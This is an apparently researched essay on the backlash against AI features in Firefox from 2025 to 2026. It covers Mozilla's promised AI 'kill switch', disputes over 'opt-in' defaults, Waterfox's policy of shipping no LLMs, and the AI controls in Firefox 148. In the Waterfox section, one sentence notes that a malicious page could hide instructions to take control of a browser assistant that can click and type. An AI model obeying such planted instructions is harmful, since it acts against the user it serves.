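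In Blizzrdball's thread, a forum regular explained how to submit feedback to Mozilla's developers. Blizzrdball replied that a handful of developers shared their concerns but didn't set the direction, and asked how users could reach the people who did. Paul, another respondent, suggested using the settings. Blizzrdball said they wouldn't have opened the thread if the settings were enough. Paul then closed the thread, saying Blizzrdball had already been told where to send feedback.

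### "Nobody asked for this"

Perhaps the most common complaint was that nobody wanted AI in Firefox. That was certainly not true of all 200 million users, and Varma had said in October that some liked the AI features while others "really dislike them". Several people made a better argument, which didn't depend on how many users wanted AI. habitualyIronic wrote that Firefox doesn't come with most computers, so its users are people who went looking for something different. Dorium compared Mozilla to a cola company that changes its recipe to taste more like its rival's, taking away the drink its own customers like to attract people who already have one.

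When Dash wrote about AI Window in November, he was thinking about people who don't use Firefox. At the Mozilla Festival, he pointed out how many of them already use AI, and the first response was often that employers and software companies force it on people. Dash agreed, but thought many people also enjoy using it, for instance to make pictures that experts find tasteless.

He asked the critics which browser those people should use. He considered OpenAI's Atlas so hostile to the open web that even sophisticated users might not notice everything it did. He said somebody would have to decide what an acceptable AI product looked like, build it and persuade people to use it.

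Dash also criticised Mozilla for presenting AI Window in a way he thought had served its own team and the community poorly. He wanted Mozilla to market Firefox as "the best AI browser for people who hate Big AI" and to warn the public about what the big chatbots do. Mozilla moved some way towards this in October 2026 with an advertising campaign against tracking and unwanted AI, which Tech Times UK's *'What Happened to the Internet?'* (2026) covered.

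Dash and eevee drew opposite conclusions from Firefox's early success. Dash argued that Firefox won by protecting ordinary people from the web as they actually used it, so it should now protect people who use AI. According to eevee, Firefox won because it had features its rival lacked, so it should now build something "Chrome cannot do", which rules out an AI assistant because Chrome already has one.

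They could both be right if Mozilla made an assistant that Google could not copy without hurting its own business. It is less clear whether many people would switch browsers for one. Pop-up advertisements annoyed the people who saw them, so a browser that blocked them was easy to recommend. The harm from giving a chatbot too much personal information is much harder to notice, and Dash himself wrote that regular users "have no idea how creepy the Big AI companies are".

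Fishman's argument, made after Mozilla released the off switch, was more about Mozilla's purpose. He said Mozilla had "never sat on the sidelines" in 25 years, and that AI would have a big effect on how people reach information online. Techlore's writer agreed, adding that if Mozilla stayed out of AI, Google and Microsoft would decide what AI in browsers looked like.

Fishman also replied to people who wanted no AI anywhere. He asked them to imagine being blind and relying on image descriptions, which most people who post images never write. This is a persuasive argument for AI-generated image descriptions, and it shows why "nobody wants AI" was too broad. But it does little to justify a chat assistant, which Mozilla had just announced when the November protest began.

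### Harm to other people

In late December, Hidde de Vries, a former Mozilla employee, published a blog post telling Mozilla that he wanted "a more responsible approach for all" rather than a "kill switch". He argued that an off switch protects only the person who uses it, while AI in a browser with many millions of users can also hurt other people.

He was not hostile to Mozilla. He already used a fork of Firefox without AI and had sighed aloud at the announcement, but when he read about the features, he found them "fairly sensible". He thought translation was helpful, and liked being able to translate only part of a page because it used less energy. Tab grouping and image descriptions also seemed useful to him, although many screen readers already described images and he wasn't sure how many people needed the browser to do it. He was less convinced by chat and summaries. He welcomed the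 switch, partly because it would help his fork keep up with Firefox.

His examples of people harmed were those further radicalised by biased summaries, students who summarise everything and never learn to take in a long text, and people in poor mental health who get dangerous recommendations from a chatbot. He also worried about electricity grids putting data centres ahead of hospitals, which he said had happened during a power cut in Spain. Turning off AI in his own browser would not make any of these people safer.

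Many forum users had made a cruder version of this argument. *Anti-AI* listed water use, copyright breaches and racist and misogynist training material among its objections, and one person on Mozilla Connect wanted "water in the Colorado River". De Vries likewise blamed AI companies for taking artists' work and refusing to share verifiable data on their energy use. He said none of this was Mozilla's fault, but it explained why people distrusted a company that sounded excited about AI.

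A commenter called julienw, who seems to have worked on the browser, was surprised that the first version of de Vries's post didn't mention that most of Firefox's AI features used local models. De Vries replied that this was "great" and confirmed his feeling that Mozilla was taking care. He added local models to the post on 27 December. The next day he changed his request for "better defaults" to "(even) better defaults", to clarify that he was asking Mozilla to do better at something it was already trying to do.

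The correction weakens part of his argument. A small model on a laptop doesn't need a data centre each time someone uses it, and translating a page or naming a group of tabs is unlikely to radicalise anyone. Most of the harms he described would come from chatbots and summaries. Dash's point also applies to these, because many people who chat with an assistant in Firefox would otherwise use ChatGPT. Mozilla's version might therefore add little harm, and might even reduce it overall if it was safer. But this applies only to people who would have used AI anyway. A browser that shows everyone a summary button will also attract some who wouldn't have, which is why de Vries cared so much about defaults.

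He wanted AI features to be properly opt-in. Once a user had refused one, he thought Mozilla should never turn it back on, even if its developers believed the user was missing something amazing. He wanted Mozilla to introduce AI features carefully, be honest about the risks and try to reduce harm to people who weren't using them. He thought sustainable models should be the default, with less sustainable ones available to people who needed better quality. He also asked for plenty of room in Mozilla's plans for features without AI, and for no hype. If Mozilla did this, he would find it easier to recommend Firefox to friends and to the organisations he worked for.

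## The promise of an off switch and the dispute over "opt-in"

Mozilla responded to the protest within about two days. Enzor-DeMeo promised a "kill switch" for AI, and a Firefox developer repeated the promise in more detail, adding that every AI feature would be opt-in. People would be able to test the switch in a few months. The term "opt-in" started a new argument because users and Mozilla meant different things by it.

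### The two promises

Enzor-DeMeo replied first, in a Reddit comment answering the open letter that had asked for leaders who listened to users. GamingOnLinux's *Firefox dev clarifies there will be an AI 'kill switch'* (2025) reproduces the comment. He wrote that a browser has to work for "just about everyone on the planet", including Linux users, students, parents and "people who never change a default setting". Their needs sometimes conflict, and he said it was not his job to ignore one group to serve another. He promised a clear way to turn AI features off, writing that "a real kill switch is coming in Q1 of 2026."

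The next day, Jake Archibald, who leads Mozilla's work with web developers, posted a thread on Bluesky and on the Firefox for Web Developers account on Mastodon, according to TechRadar's *Firefox responds to AI backlash by promising a 'kill switch'*. He wrote that Firefox would have an option "to completely disable all AI features" and that this had not been made clear. Mozilla's developers had been calling it the AI kill switch. He was sure it would be released under "a less murderous name", but said the nickname showed how seriously they took it.

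Archibald then said that all AI features would be opt-in, but that there were "grey areas" in what the term meant to different people, and gave a new toolbar button as an example. He said the kill switch would unambiguously remove "all that stuff" and never show it in future.

He asked only that people not have "the opposite of faith" in Mozilla's direction and assume it would do the wrong thing. He promised that everything would be opt-in, but acknowledged that he didn't work on the AI features himself. In his comment, Enzor-DeMeo promised an off switch but did not mention opt-in.

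Archibald's thread initially overshadowed the comment by Enzor-DeMeo, the chief executive. GamingOnLinux reported the thread and added his comment on 19 December, after Mozilla contacted the site about it. The standard reply to complaints on Mozilla Support reused several of Enzor-DeMeo's sentences but promised only "increased user controls", which could have meant much less than a kill switch.

Mozilla's promise of an off switch did not satisfy everyone. GamingOnLinux's owner was glad of a simple switch but still "very uneasy" because Mozilla was putting resources into AI at all. One commenter on the site, Cyril, wrote that Mozilla had "no room for more mistakes" and that the switch had better work perfectly. Another, doragasu, had already moved to LibreWolf, a fork of Firefox, after decades of loyalty, and guessed that the switch would reset itself with every update.

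### What counts as opt-in

Suppose an update adds a toolbar button that opens a chatbot. The code arrives with the update, and the button appears the next time Firefox starts. If the user clicks the button, chooses a chatbot and types a question, the text goes to the company that runs the chatbot. The chatbot runs in the cloud, so there is no model to download, but Firefox must download one before it can run local features, such as suggesting tabs for a group.

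Both sides agreed that Firefox should not send anyone's text to an AI company without asking, but they disagreed about what Mozilla could do before asking.

| What "opt-in" means | Installing the code | Showing the button | Downloading a model | Sending text to an AI company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user must agree before AI runs (Mozilla) | Allowed | Allowed | Needs consent | Needs consent |
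| The feature must stay hidden until the user turns it on | Allowed | Needs consent | Needs consent | Needs consent |
| The feature must be a separate download | Needs consent | Needs consent | Needs consent | Needs consent |

Under Mozilla's definition of "opt-in", the toolbar button is fine because it does nothing until someone clicks it. People who wanted features hidden by default would let Mozilla install the button's code but not display the button. In the comments on Holguin's article *After backlash over Firefox AI plans*, Efi Jovanovic took the strictest view, that Mozilla should leave the code out of the browser and download it only after the user pressed a button to consent. Others asked Mozilla to do this by offering the features as extensions.

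Each definition addresses a different complaint. People worried about privacy mainly need to know that nothing leaves their computer without permission, and Mozilla's definition covers that. Telemetry, by contrast, is opt-out under any of these definitions, because Firefox sends it unless the user objects. A rule that allows the button doesn't help people who are tired of companies advertising AI to them. Those who think the code makes Firefox bloated or less secure wouldn't be helped even by hiding the button.

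### Whether an off switch proves that AI was on

Jovanovic also argued that the kill switch disproved Archibald's claim, because if people need a button to disable AI, it must have been on by default, "making the killswitch opt out, definitionally". Many others made this argument, but it treats offering a feature and using it as the same thing. Junk mail is similar. Receiving leaflets is opt-out, because they keep coming until the householder puts up a "no junk mail" sticker, but buying anything from them is still opt-in.

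Mozilla eventually said much the same. On 2 February 2026, the Firefox for Web Developers account announced in a Mastodon thread, *AI Controls (formerly 'kill switch') are landing in today's Firefox Nightly*, that people could try the settings in this test version of Firefox. The person replying for the account, probably Archibald, told a user that "we mostly refrain" from the term "opt-in" because people defined it differently. Some had said a feature was opt-in only if even its buttons came in a separate program.

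A user called ninafelwitch, for whom opt-in meant "disabled until I explicitly enable it", replied, "What bullshit is this?" firefoxwebdevs answered that this was already the case, since no model downloads until the user engages with the feature, and gave tab grouping as an example. When someone creates a tab group, Firefox shows a button for suggesting more tabs. Clicking it opens a second screen, where the user can choose to use AI or cancel. If they cancel, nothing downloads.

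ninafelwitch accepted that this was technically opt-in, but asked whether "cancel" would dismiss the message for good. It would not. The button returns the next time the user creates a group, and removing it requires a trip to the settings. While explaining this, firefoxwebdevs noticed that the link on the screen led to the general settings instead of the new AI page, and suggested a fix to colleagues.

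ninafelwitch and firefoxwebdevs mostly agreed on the facts by the end of their exchange. ninafelwitch said that the AI's reading of tabs was opt-in but that "this AI nonsense in general" was not. firefoxwebdevs agreed that using and downloading AI was the user's choice, while "the offer of using & downloading it isn't", and said the other definition of "opt-in" was reasonable too.

The temporary "cancel" is the weakest part of Mozilla's case. Firefox prompts users before it uses AI, but a refusal lasts only if they repeat it in the settings. A "never" button would have been closer to what most people mean by a choice.

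The labels in the new settings caused similar confusion. Each feature could be Available, Enabled or Blocked, and a user called Tony2077 asked how Available differed from Enabled. stef, a Mozilla product manager, explained in *Try out AI controls in Firefox (Nightly)* that an available feature is visible but inactive until the user opts in. Tony2077 thought people would struggle with the distinction, and that some would say Mozilla had opted them in if a feature was available by default.

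Mozilla's *How to turn off AI features in Firefox* defines Available as "you can see and use the feature" and Enabled as "you've opted in to use it". A reader could reasonably conclude that an available feature needs no opt-in, which is the opposite of what stef had said.

Mozilla had called AI Window "completely opt-in" in November, and Archibald had applied the term to every AI feature in December. By February, the account he had used for that promise was mostly avoiding the term. Firefox's behaviour had not become less cautious since then, but people who had taken "opt-in" to mean that they would not see AI unless they looked for it had some reason to feel misled.

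### The argument over defaults

Many users wanted Mozilla to turn the new block on by default. One of the first people to reply to firefoxwebdevs, trey, wrote, "Great! Now make AI opt-in, not opt-out!" On Mozilla's forum, PurpleRaccoon argued that Firefox should block AI by default and, when someone unblocks it, explain how that affects privacy and ask for confirmation. It's FOSS, a Linux news site, pointed out that Mozilla left the block off by default.

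The Mastodon user ivanvector compared this to a 1990s Canadian scandal in which a telecoms company added a package of specialty channels to all its customers' bills, then said that anyone who didn't want them should have called to cancel. Canada and several provinces later outlawed the practice. In both cases, people who don't want something have to take action to refuse it. The comparison is unfair in one respect, because the Canadian customers owed money if they did nothing, while a Firefox user who ignores a chatbot button loses neither money nor data.

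firefoxwebdevs defended the default by saying that people might think "ugh AI", dismiss everything, and miss useful features such as translation. They admitted to "guessing a little". The risk is real, because translation had been in Firefox since 2023 and many of its users probably didn't think of it as AI. If Mozilla had blocked it in an update, they would have lost something they already used and might not have known where to find it.

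That is a good reason not to block translation, but a poor reason to show everyone a chatbot. Mozilla could have left the older features alone and hidden the rest.

Mozilla could also have asked users whether they wanted the AI features. ninafelwitch suggested a message after the update with two buttons, "activate" and "dismiss", and lele1 proposed something similar on the forum. Alarm-Siren, who had "zero interest in AI stuff" but liked the new settings, wanted Firefox to ask people when they first installed it. Asking would have interrupted people who don't care either way, and the wording of the question would have influenced their answers. But it would have settled much of the argument about consent, because nobody could say that Mozilla had treated their silence as agreement.

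Defaults matter so much because few people change them. People who feel strongly about AI will find the chatbot or the off switch on their own, so Mozilla was mainly choosing for people with no strong opinion, a group Enzor-DeMeo had included in his Reddit comment. Some of them will try AI features if Firefox shows them by default, but most will never know the features exist if it hides them.

One forum user defended the existing default, telling critics that every AI feature had been optional even before the new settings, that many people liked the features, and that those who didn't were not disadvantaged. On Mastodon, Archibald told a critic that so many people on the site disliked AI that their dislike was "not really useful" as evidence. He was right that the sample was skewed, but a user called hausgeist asked what evidence would be useful and whether collecting feedback had any effect.

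### Whether the protest caused the switch

Mozilla began planning a switch before December. In October, Varma promised simpler controls by the middle of 2026, according to PiunikaWeb, and on 14 November Mozilla said it was working on a single switch. In a post of 16 December, quoted in *New Mozilla CEO*, Enzor-DeMeo also promised that AI would be easy to turn off.

By then, organisations could already turn off much of Firefox's AI. Windows Report's *Firefox now lets you disable AI* describes a policy in Firefox 144, added after requests on the code-hosting site GitHub, that let administrators disable the chatbot sidebar, link previews and other features on all their computers. The policy did not turn off image descriptions in PDFs. Ordinary users had to change nine preferences in about:config, which would disable most of the AI but not necessarily all of it.

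Archibald's remark about the internal name is weaker evidence, because he wrote it two days after the announcement, which is long enough for a team to invent a nickname. Techzine's *Mozilla tries to quell turmoil, promises AI 'kill switch'* took the remark as confirmation that the "kill switch" was already circulating inside Mozilla. Given the November statement, it probably was.

The switch was still unfinished in December. It was more work than it looked, because Mozilla had to bring separately built features under one control and make sure that it would also cover future ones. A user, signez, complained to firefoxwebdevs that "a toggle in preferences" should have arrived months earlier. Firefox already had a preference that sounded like a master switch, browser.ml.enable, but julienw reported in *browser.ml.enable doesn't control the control menu nor the sidebar's AI chatbot* that the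 chatbot stayed visible when the preference was off. Dash, who had asked for an off button in November, also wanted Mozilla to explain how "extraordinarily expensive" it is to maintain a setting for the lifetime of a global product.

Mozilla's leaders have since given slightly different accounts of why the work became urgent. In August 2026, Enzor-DeMeo wrote that Mozilla "expedited" the switch after his announcement, "not just because of the backlash" but because he too was annoyed at seeing AI everywhere. He described building it as one of his first decisions as chief executive. That account can't be complete, because Mozilla had said it was working on a switch a month before he took the job. He may have decided to bring it forward.

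Varma's version points to an earlier date. In heise online's *Head of Firefox*, an interview from around the launch, he said that Mozilla had "actually paused releasing AI features" and had moved its teams onto the controls for "the last 3 months". Counting back from late February gives late November, after the AI Window protest but before Enzor-DeMeo's post, though Varma may have been giving a rough figure. Holding back new features to finish an off switch shows that Mozilla took the complaints seriously, whichever protest prompted it.

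Varma was more general on Mozilla's podcast. In *Ajit Varma on Firefox's new AI controls*, he said that feedback over the past year had shown that some users did not want AI "now or in the future", so Mozilla had prioritised the controls. Mozilla's announcement, *AI controls are coming to Firefox*, also credits "listening to our community" and the company's commitment to choice.

These explanations all came after the protest, when Mozilla had reason to claim both that it listens to users and that it had always planned to offer a choice. The October and November statements are better evidence because they predate the December backlash. They show that users' complaints led to the switch, but that the complaints began well before Enzor-DeMeo's post.

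The December protest probably led Mozilla to release the switch sooner. Varma had set a deadline of mid-2026, Enzor-DeMeo moved it to the end of March, and Mozilla released the settings on 24 February. Mozilla might have met the March deadline anyway, since it was already working on the switch in November, but after Enzor-DeMeo's reply people would have noticed a delay.

Feedback also changed what the switch did. The planned version could not block all current and future AI while leaving a chosen feature on. After noticing this, firefoxwebdevs got involved and successfully pushed for that option. People had specifically asked to keep translation.

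## Waterfox's refusal to include language models

On the day Enzor-DeMeo published his plan for Firefox, Alex Kontos promised to keep large language models (LLMs) out of Waterfox, a browser he makes from Firefox's code. He objected to what an LLM would do inside a browser, so Mozilla's off switch could not fully resolve his objection. He was keeping Firefox's translation tool, which is also AI, so he had to explain how it differed from an LLM.

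### A browser built from Firefox

Waterfox is a fork of Firefox, meaning a separate program made by copying Firefox's source code and changing it. Kontos started it in 2011, when he was 16, because he had trouble finding a 64-bit version of Firefox, according to an interview with him in *Fifteen Years of Waterfox* (Quips, 2026). He sold it to a company called System1 in 2020 and made it independent again in 2023. He now works on it alone, with occasional help from volunteers.

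One person can't write a modern browser from scratch. Kontos starts from Firefox ESR, according to heise's *Waterfox positions itself as an AI-free Firefox alternative*. Firefox ESR is a version for organisations that gets regular security fixes but new features much less often. He then makes his own changes, such as turning telemetry off by default.

He also relies on Mozilla to develop Gecko, the engine that turns a web page's code into what people see on screen. He told Quips that Gecko is hard to separate from the rest of Firefox and that he would be willing to work with WebKit, the engine in Apple's Safari. Mozilla has warned that it might stop developing Gecko if it lost Google's payments.

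Waterfox receives Mozilla's AI features with the rest of Firefox's code. As one user on FreeBSD Forums pointed out, "removing options is not the same as modifying the core". Switching a feature off is usually easy, but a developer who deletes its code may have to repeat some of the work whenever Mozilla changes the code around it.

### The user's agent

In *No AI\* Here*, Kontos (2025) accepted that AI browsers threatened Mozilla and that it urgently needed income from sources other than search. He trusted Mozilla to do what it thought best for users, but he thought it was making "a fundamental mistake".

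Kontos started from the technical term for a browser, "user agent", so called because it fetches and displays pages on the user's behalf. He thought that an LLM placed between the user and the browser would become "a user agent user agent", interpreting the user's wishes for the browser and interpreting the web for the user. He wrote that it would reorganise people's tabs, rewrite their history and decide what they saw, using logic they could not examine.

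In December 2025, Firefox suggested tabs for a group after the user had started one, and none of its AI features rewrote anyone's history. Kontos's argument is much stronger against an assistant that reads web pages and gives the user its own answers instead, or that carries out tasks by itself. Enzor-DeMeo had not said how far Firefox would go in that direction, so Kontos had reason to worry.

He also wrote that LLMs are black boxes, because people cannot audit them, check their behaviour or truly understand what they do with data. He contrasted them with Bergamot, the project behind Firefox's translation feature. He called Bergamot transparent and auditable because it only translates text, runs locally and lets people inspect the model. The asterisk in his title marked this exception. In a footnote, he invited readers to correct his understanding of LLMs.

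### Testing the contrast with translation

Readers on Hacker News objected that translation also uses a neural network, a program that works from numbers learned in training rather than from rules a programmer wrote. They pointed out that some of Firefox's language models run on the user's own device.

Both objections are sound. Nobody can tell from a translation model's numerical weights why it chose one word over another. And the small language model that summarised articles in Firefox's link previews was as open to inspection as Bergamot, since anyone could run it on their own computer and study its output.

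Kontos edited the post the next day, writing that he had come back to the passage "with fresh eyes" and could have presented it better. He explained that, in a browser, he trusted "constrained, single purpose models with somewhat verifiable outputs" more than general-purpose models with broad access to his browsing, even if both were neural networks.

This is a better distinction, though its weakest part is the idea that users can check the output. Kontos gave the example of watching text go in and a translation come out, then comparing the results for consistency. But a model can be consistently wrong, and someone who needs a translation from Finnish usually can't tell. A summary of an article in the reader's own language is easier to check, because the reader can read the article.

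A translation model's limited task and access are good reasons to treat it less strictly than an assistant. It receives a page and returns text, so if it fails, the user gets a bad translation. An assistant that can see several tabs and the browsing history may combine information that the user never meant to put together. If it can also click and type, a malicious page could use hidden instructions to control it, an attack known as prompt injection.

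Kontos's argument about access does not justify rejecting every LLM. Firefox's link previews gave a general-purpose model one narrow task and only the beginning of an article that the user had chosen. That access was about as limited as in translation, but Kontos's promise ruled the feature out because of the type of model. A simple ban is easier for one person to explain and enforce than a judgement about each feature, which may be reason enough to have one.

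Quips raised a different problem, telling Kontos that Mozilla's translation engine was trained on copyrighted text collected from the web. Kontos had not known that the collection, ParaCrawl, included copyrighted text. He said it arguably failed to respect "the spirit of creator consent" but seemed to be legal in many countries, and he wanted to do more research before forming an opinion. People who reject LLMs because companies trained them on other people's work could object to the translation models for the same reason, and Kontos's distinction between narrow and general models doesn't address that objection.

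### When the feature is off, and when it is on

Firefox users who dislike LLMs can leave those features off, and they then send nothing to a model. Outsiders can check this by reading Firefox's public code and watching which servers the browser contacts, though a user on FreeBSD Forums asked whether "the user is just supposed to trust that it's disabled". heise noted that Mozilla had not yet disclosed whether its planned switch would block network connections or only hide buttons.

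Kontos had anticipated the objection. He wrote that it was "fine" for people to be able to turn AI off, but asked how they would keep track of a black box that was on and know it wasn't "quietly reshaping" their browsing. He thought monitoring it would be overwhelming.

That is a serious question for anyone who uses an assistant, and neither open source code nor an off switch resolves it. But it gives people who never turn the assistant on little reason to leave Firefox. Kontos also argued that Mozilla would not need an opt-out if it weren't building AI deeply into the browser. This doesn't follow, because browsers have switches for many minor features, and Waterfox itself soon had a policy that depended on switches.

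### From "full stop" to "by default"

In December, Kontos wrote that Waterfox would not include LLMs, "Full stop." In the next sentence, he limited this to LLMs in their current form and to the foreseeable future. On 23 January he set out the details in Waterfox's *LLM Usage Memorandum* (2026), a one-page policy under which the browser includes no LLMs "by default".

The policy rules out making an LLM a default layer of the browser, putting AI agents between users and the web, and adding mandatory LLM features. Users may still install extensions that connect to AI services. They may also re-enable AI features that Waterfox has "purposefully disabled", and Kontos told Quips that Waterfox had toggles for this.

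If people can turn a Firefox feature back on in Waterfox, at least some of the feature's code must still be there. Not all Waterfox users realised this. In a thread called *Firefox going AI, to the surprise of nobody* on the forum of another browser, Pale Moon, a user called Mæstro reassured someone that Waterfox omits the relevant code.

The two browsers therefore differ less than the title "No AI" suggests. Waterfox disables the LLM features but users can look for them, while Firefox shows the features and users can choose to use or block them. But this difference mattered to protesters who thought a feature should stay hidden until the user turned it on.

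Kontos also claimed that Waterfox was more accountable than many forks because it had a legal entity, a privacy policy and terms of use. He credited this with persuading outside companies to let Waterfox play protected video from streaming services. A company gives users someone to hold responsible, but Kontos is the company's only director, and the LLM policy lets him change his position as long as he documents and publishes the change. Users have to trust him much as Firefox users have to trust Mozilla, although he has so far given them less reason for doubt.

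His finances also depend more on big companies than his browser's reputation might suggest. He told Quips that things had been "great" until Microsoft ended its Bing search partnerships, after which other search companies became more demanding. He responded by launching a private search service funded by subscriptions. Like Mozilla, he needed an alternative to search deals, but he had no browser engine or large staff to pay for. That makes it easier for him to serve a small group of people who don't want AI.

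### Demands for software untouched by AI

By September 2026, some Waterfox users expected more than a browser without LLMs. After criticising the privacy policy of Mozilla's partnership with the AI company Mistral, Kontos caused "quite a stir" by adding that LLMs were useful tools that needed boundaries. Some users demanded that he drop all "AI commits", which he took to mean code changes from Mozilla that involved AI.

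In *Where Waterfox stands on AI and LLMs*, Kontos (2026) repeated that Waterfox would not incorporate LLMs and said this would probably never change. But he called it impossible to find a browser developed without LLMs, since every major browser engine had used them in some form. He wrote that LLMs had found more than 423 security bugs in Firefox and 21 previously unknown ones in ffmpeg, a widely used program for processing video, and that rejecting the fixes would be "cutting off your nose to spite your face".

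He was right about the fixes. Mozilla publishes them, and attackers can study them to work out what was wrong. A fork that left them out would leave its users with a browser that has known vulnerabilities.

Someone could, though, welcome an LLM that finds bugs and still object to one that writes the browser's code. Kontos defended both uses, noting that Debian, a version of Linux, had voted to allow responsible use of generative AI and that the Linux kernel had instructions for AI coding assistants. It would be hard to keep AI-written code out of a Firefox fork anyway, because Mozilla's *Firefox AI Coding Policy* lets contributors use AI tools if a human takes responsibility for the result.

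Kontos had never promised to avoid AI in his own work. A day after his December post, someone on Mastodon asked whether Waterfox used or accepted code written by LLMs, and whether an artist had made the astronaut picture on its website's error page. In February he told Quips that he used AI to search code and as a cleverer form of autocomplete, but found it useless for anything new. He thought contributors should disclose their use of AI, particularly for big changes, because he could not review every line as thoroughly as a larger team could. He also said that "AI-free" wasn't his exact stance, though some users had evidently read the title of his first post that way despite its asterisk.

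Kontos was less persuasive when he listed everyday uses of AI, including spam filters, autocorrect and the face recognition that unlocks phones. These examples show that nobody can avoid every kind of AI without giving up most modern technology, but many of the people protesting against Firefox used "AI" loosely to mean chatbots and image generators. He shared several of their concerns, condemning the environmental damage and writing that AI-generated music and art often amounted to theft.

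He also called a blanket rejection of AI "ableist", because translation and image descriptions help people who would otherwise be excluded. The charge is fair against people who want those features removed for everyone, but not against those who only want them turned off in their own browser.

In December he had argued against LLMs mostly on the grounds of control, but in the September post he stressed the privacy risk of sending browsing data to other companies. He added that even a local LLM could be risky unless its user had developed it from scratch. Applied consistently, that test would also exclude the translation models, which Waterfox did not train. The December edit, which emphasised narrow tasks and limited access, is still the better defence of his rule.

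### Vivaldi and Pale Moon

Vivaldi, a browser company, had taken a similar position before Mozilla's announcement. It promised not to use an LLM for a chatbot, summaries or filling in forms "until more rigorous ways to do those things are available". It was open to other machine learning, and to AI that respected privacy, intellectual property and the open web.

Vivaldi's reasons had more to do with the web than with control of the browser. It feared that assistants would spread misinformation and make people passive. It also cited a Pew Research study in which people clicked on ordinary search results about half as often when an AI summary appeared, which means websites lose visitors. The study covered summaries on search pages, so it is only indirect evidence about a browser that summarises an article someone has already opened. But the concern about lost visits applies equally to local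 models, because a website loses the same visit wherever the summary is made.

Pale Moon promises "no DRM or A.I. integration in the browser" on its home page. (DRM is the copy protection that many streaming services require.) It has its own engine, Goanna, so Mozilla's decisions affect it less than they affect Waterfox. The drawback is that some websites will need adjustments or a second browser, according to its developers.

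Pale Moon's developers also distinguish between AI in the browser and AI used to make it. In *Pale Moon's PR Problem* (2026), a forum thread, one of them accepted AI-assisted code on condition that a human did "the other 50% of the work" by checking and understanding it. A few days later, athenian200 proposed in *Tentative LLM contribution guidelines* that contributors test such code, name the model they used and remain responsible for fixing mistakes. The project's founder, Moonchild, called the proposal a "Great write-up!" People who leave Firefox to avoid AI-assisted code may therefore still find it in Pale Moon.

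### Whether users moved

Some people left Firefox because of AI. Waterfox (2025) shared a link to Kontos's post on Mastodon, and a copy of the thread has 14 replies. One person had just downloaded Waterfox because of his statement and liked it so far. Another wrote in Portuguese that it would become their main browser on the PC. The clearest case was a third person, who said in late January that they had moved to Waterfox because of Firefox's position on AI.

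Other accounts don't show users leaving Firefox. Mæstro cited Waterfox's stance on LLMs as one reason for choosing it, but used it as a backup browser to replace a version of Chromium. A user on FreeBSD Forums planned only to test it "one of these days". People who follow browser news often have several browsers installed, so a new Waterfox download doesn't necessarily mean Firefox has lost a user.

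These stories don't show how many people moved. heise expected Waterfox to benefit from the debate, and Quips wrote that people were rediscovering it, but neither gave user numbers. Kontos's income is only weak evidence. In February he described Waterfox's revenue as "okay" but "not much", and in September he said he was making very little from it. Many new users should have increased its search revenue, but losing the Bing partnership could have hidden the increase.

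Market share figures wouldn't settle it either. If one in every thousand Firefox users had left, the loss would be about 200,000 people, enough to matter a great deal to a browser run by one person, but Firefox's share of desktop browsing would have fallen by only about 0.004 percentage points. StatCounter's estimate had moved by more than a hundred times that amount between early October and mid-November, before Enzor-DeMeo had written about an AI browser.

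## The AI controls announced in February 2026

On 2 February 2026, ten days after Kontos published Waterfox's LLM policy, Mozilla announced the off switch it had promised Firefox users. The switch, labelled "Block AI enhancements", blocks all of Firefox's AI features together. It is on a new settings page called "AI controls", where people can also manage the features one at a time. Archibald had predicted a milder name than "kill switch", and Thurrott's *Ajit Varma on the Future of Firefox and the Open Web* called the new one sadly "more pedestrian".

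Ajit Varma, the head of Firefox, said Mozilla added the controls because people want "very different things" from AI. Many had told Mozilla they wanted nothing to do with AI, and others wanted AI tools that were "genuinely useful". Mozilla was keeping its plan for an AI browser, and The Hacker News' *Disable Generative AI Features* (2026) quoted Varma as saying that it would let people avoid AI in Firefox but would "continue to build AI features for those who want them".

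On Mastodon, a user called mike asked firefoxwebdevs whether Mozilla had really heard from both groups, because "I've literally only heard the former". As evidence, mike linked to the AI Window thread, which had only a few supporters.

stef, the product manager, asked people who tried the settings in Nightly, the test version of Firefox, whether the wording was clear, whether anything surprised them and whether anything was missing. Alarm-Siren later found some of their own suggestions in the finished version and was "pretty chuffed".

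Firefox 148 brought AI controls to all desktop users on 24 February. Mozilla's *Firefox Release Notes* (2026) cover them in one line. The same update let people block translation and added translation into Vietnamese, and into and from Traditional Chinese.

### The five features and their settings

At launch, the page covered translation, image descriptions in PDFs, tab group suggestions, link previews and the chatbot sidebar. Each feature has a drop-down menu, and Mozilla's *Block generative AI features with Firefox AI controls* explains the three possible states:

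- **Available:** Firefox shows the feature, and the user can use it.
- **Enabled:** The user has opted in.
- **Blocked:** Firefox hides the feature and won't run it. It also deletes any model it has downloaded for the feature.

Every feature starts as Available. For example, someone who opens a page in Polish may see an offer to translate it, and nothing happens if they ignore the offer.

The chatbot menu also lets the user pick a provider. At launch, the choices included Claude, ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Le Chat, from the French company Mistral. Mozilla's September list of the options, in *Choose the level of AI integration in your browser with Firefox*, did not include Copilot.

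People could already delete a feature's AI model. According to Mozilla's *On-device AI models in Firefox*, though, a deleted model comes back if the user uses the feature again. Blocking prevents this by removing the feature as well as the model.

### What "Block AI enhancements" does

The master switch blocks all five features and any AI features that Mozilla adds later. It also stops Firefox from showing pop-ups that promote AI. According to firefoxwebdevs, Mozilla chose the word "block" deliberately, because blocking a feature removes every button and menu item that leads to it, while disabling it might leave behind a button that does nothing.

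Mozilla promised that people's choices would "stay in place across updates". This mattered to users who remembered settings coming back on, and to those who had predicted that the switch would reset itself.

Blocking an AI feature does not remove its code, which comes with Firefox. One forum user, who said they worked in security, described a hypothetical attack in which a malicious website takes over the computer through a flaw in the code that passes text to a translation model. They thought the code was too new to be trusted with that much access. Blocking translation should make such an attack harder, because Firefox would no longer pass the page to the model.

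Firefox asks for confirmation before it blocks all AI features, which signez called a "scare screen" and compared to the tricks of big technology companies. Some warning is reasonable, since people may not realise that the switch also removes translation. Firefox also asks before it downloads a model, so both using AI and blocking it take an extra step.

### Blocking everything except translation

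A user who has used translation and tab suggestions but now wants no AI in Firefox can open the settings, choose AI Controls, turn on Block AI enhancements and confirm. Firefox then blocks all five features and deletes the models it had downloaded.

A week later, they need to read a page in Polish. They return to AI Controls and change translation from Blocked to Available, leaving the master switch on. Firefox can offer to translate pages again, but it has to re-download the translation model because blocking deleted it.

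| Feature | After blocking everything | After allowing translation | After the next update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | Hidden, models deleted | Available, models download again when needed | Still available |
| Image descriptions in PDFs | Firefox suggests none | Still blocked | Still blocked |
| Tab group suggestions | Firefox suggests no names or tabs | Still blocked | Still blocked |
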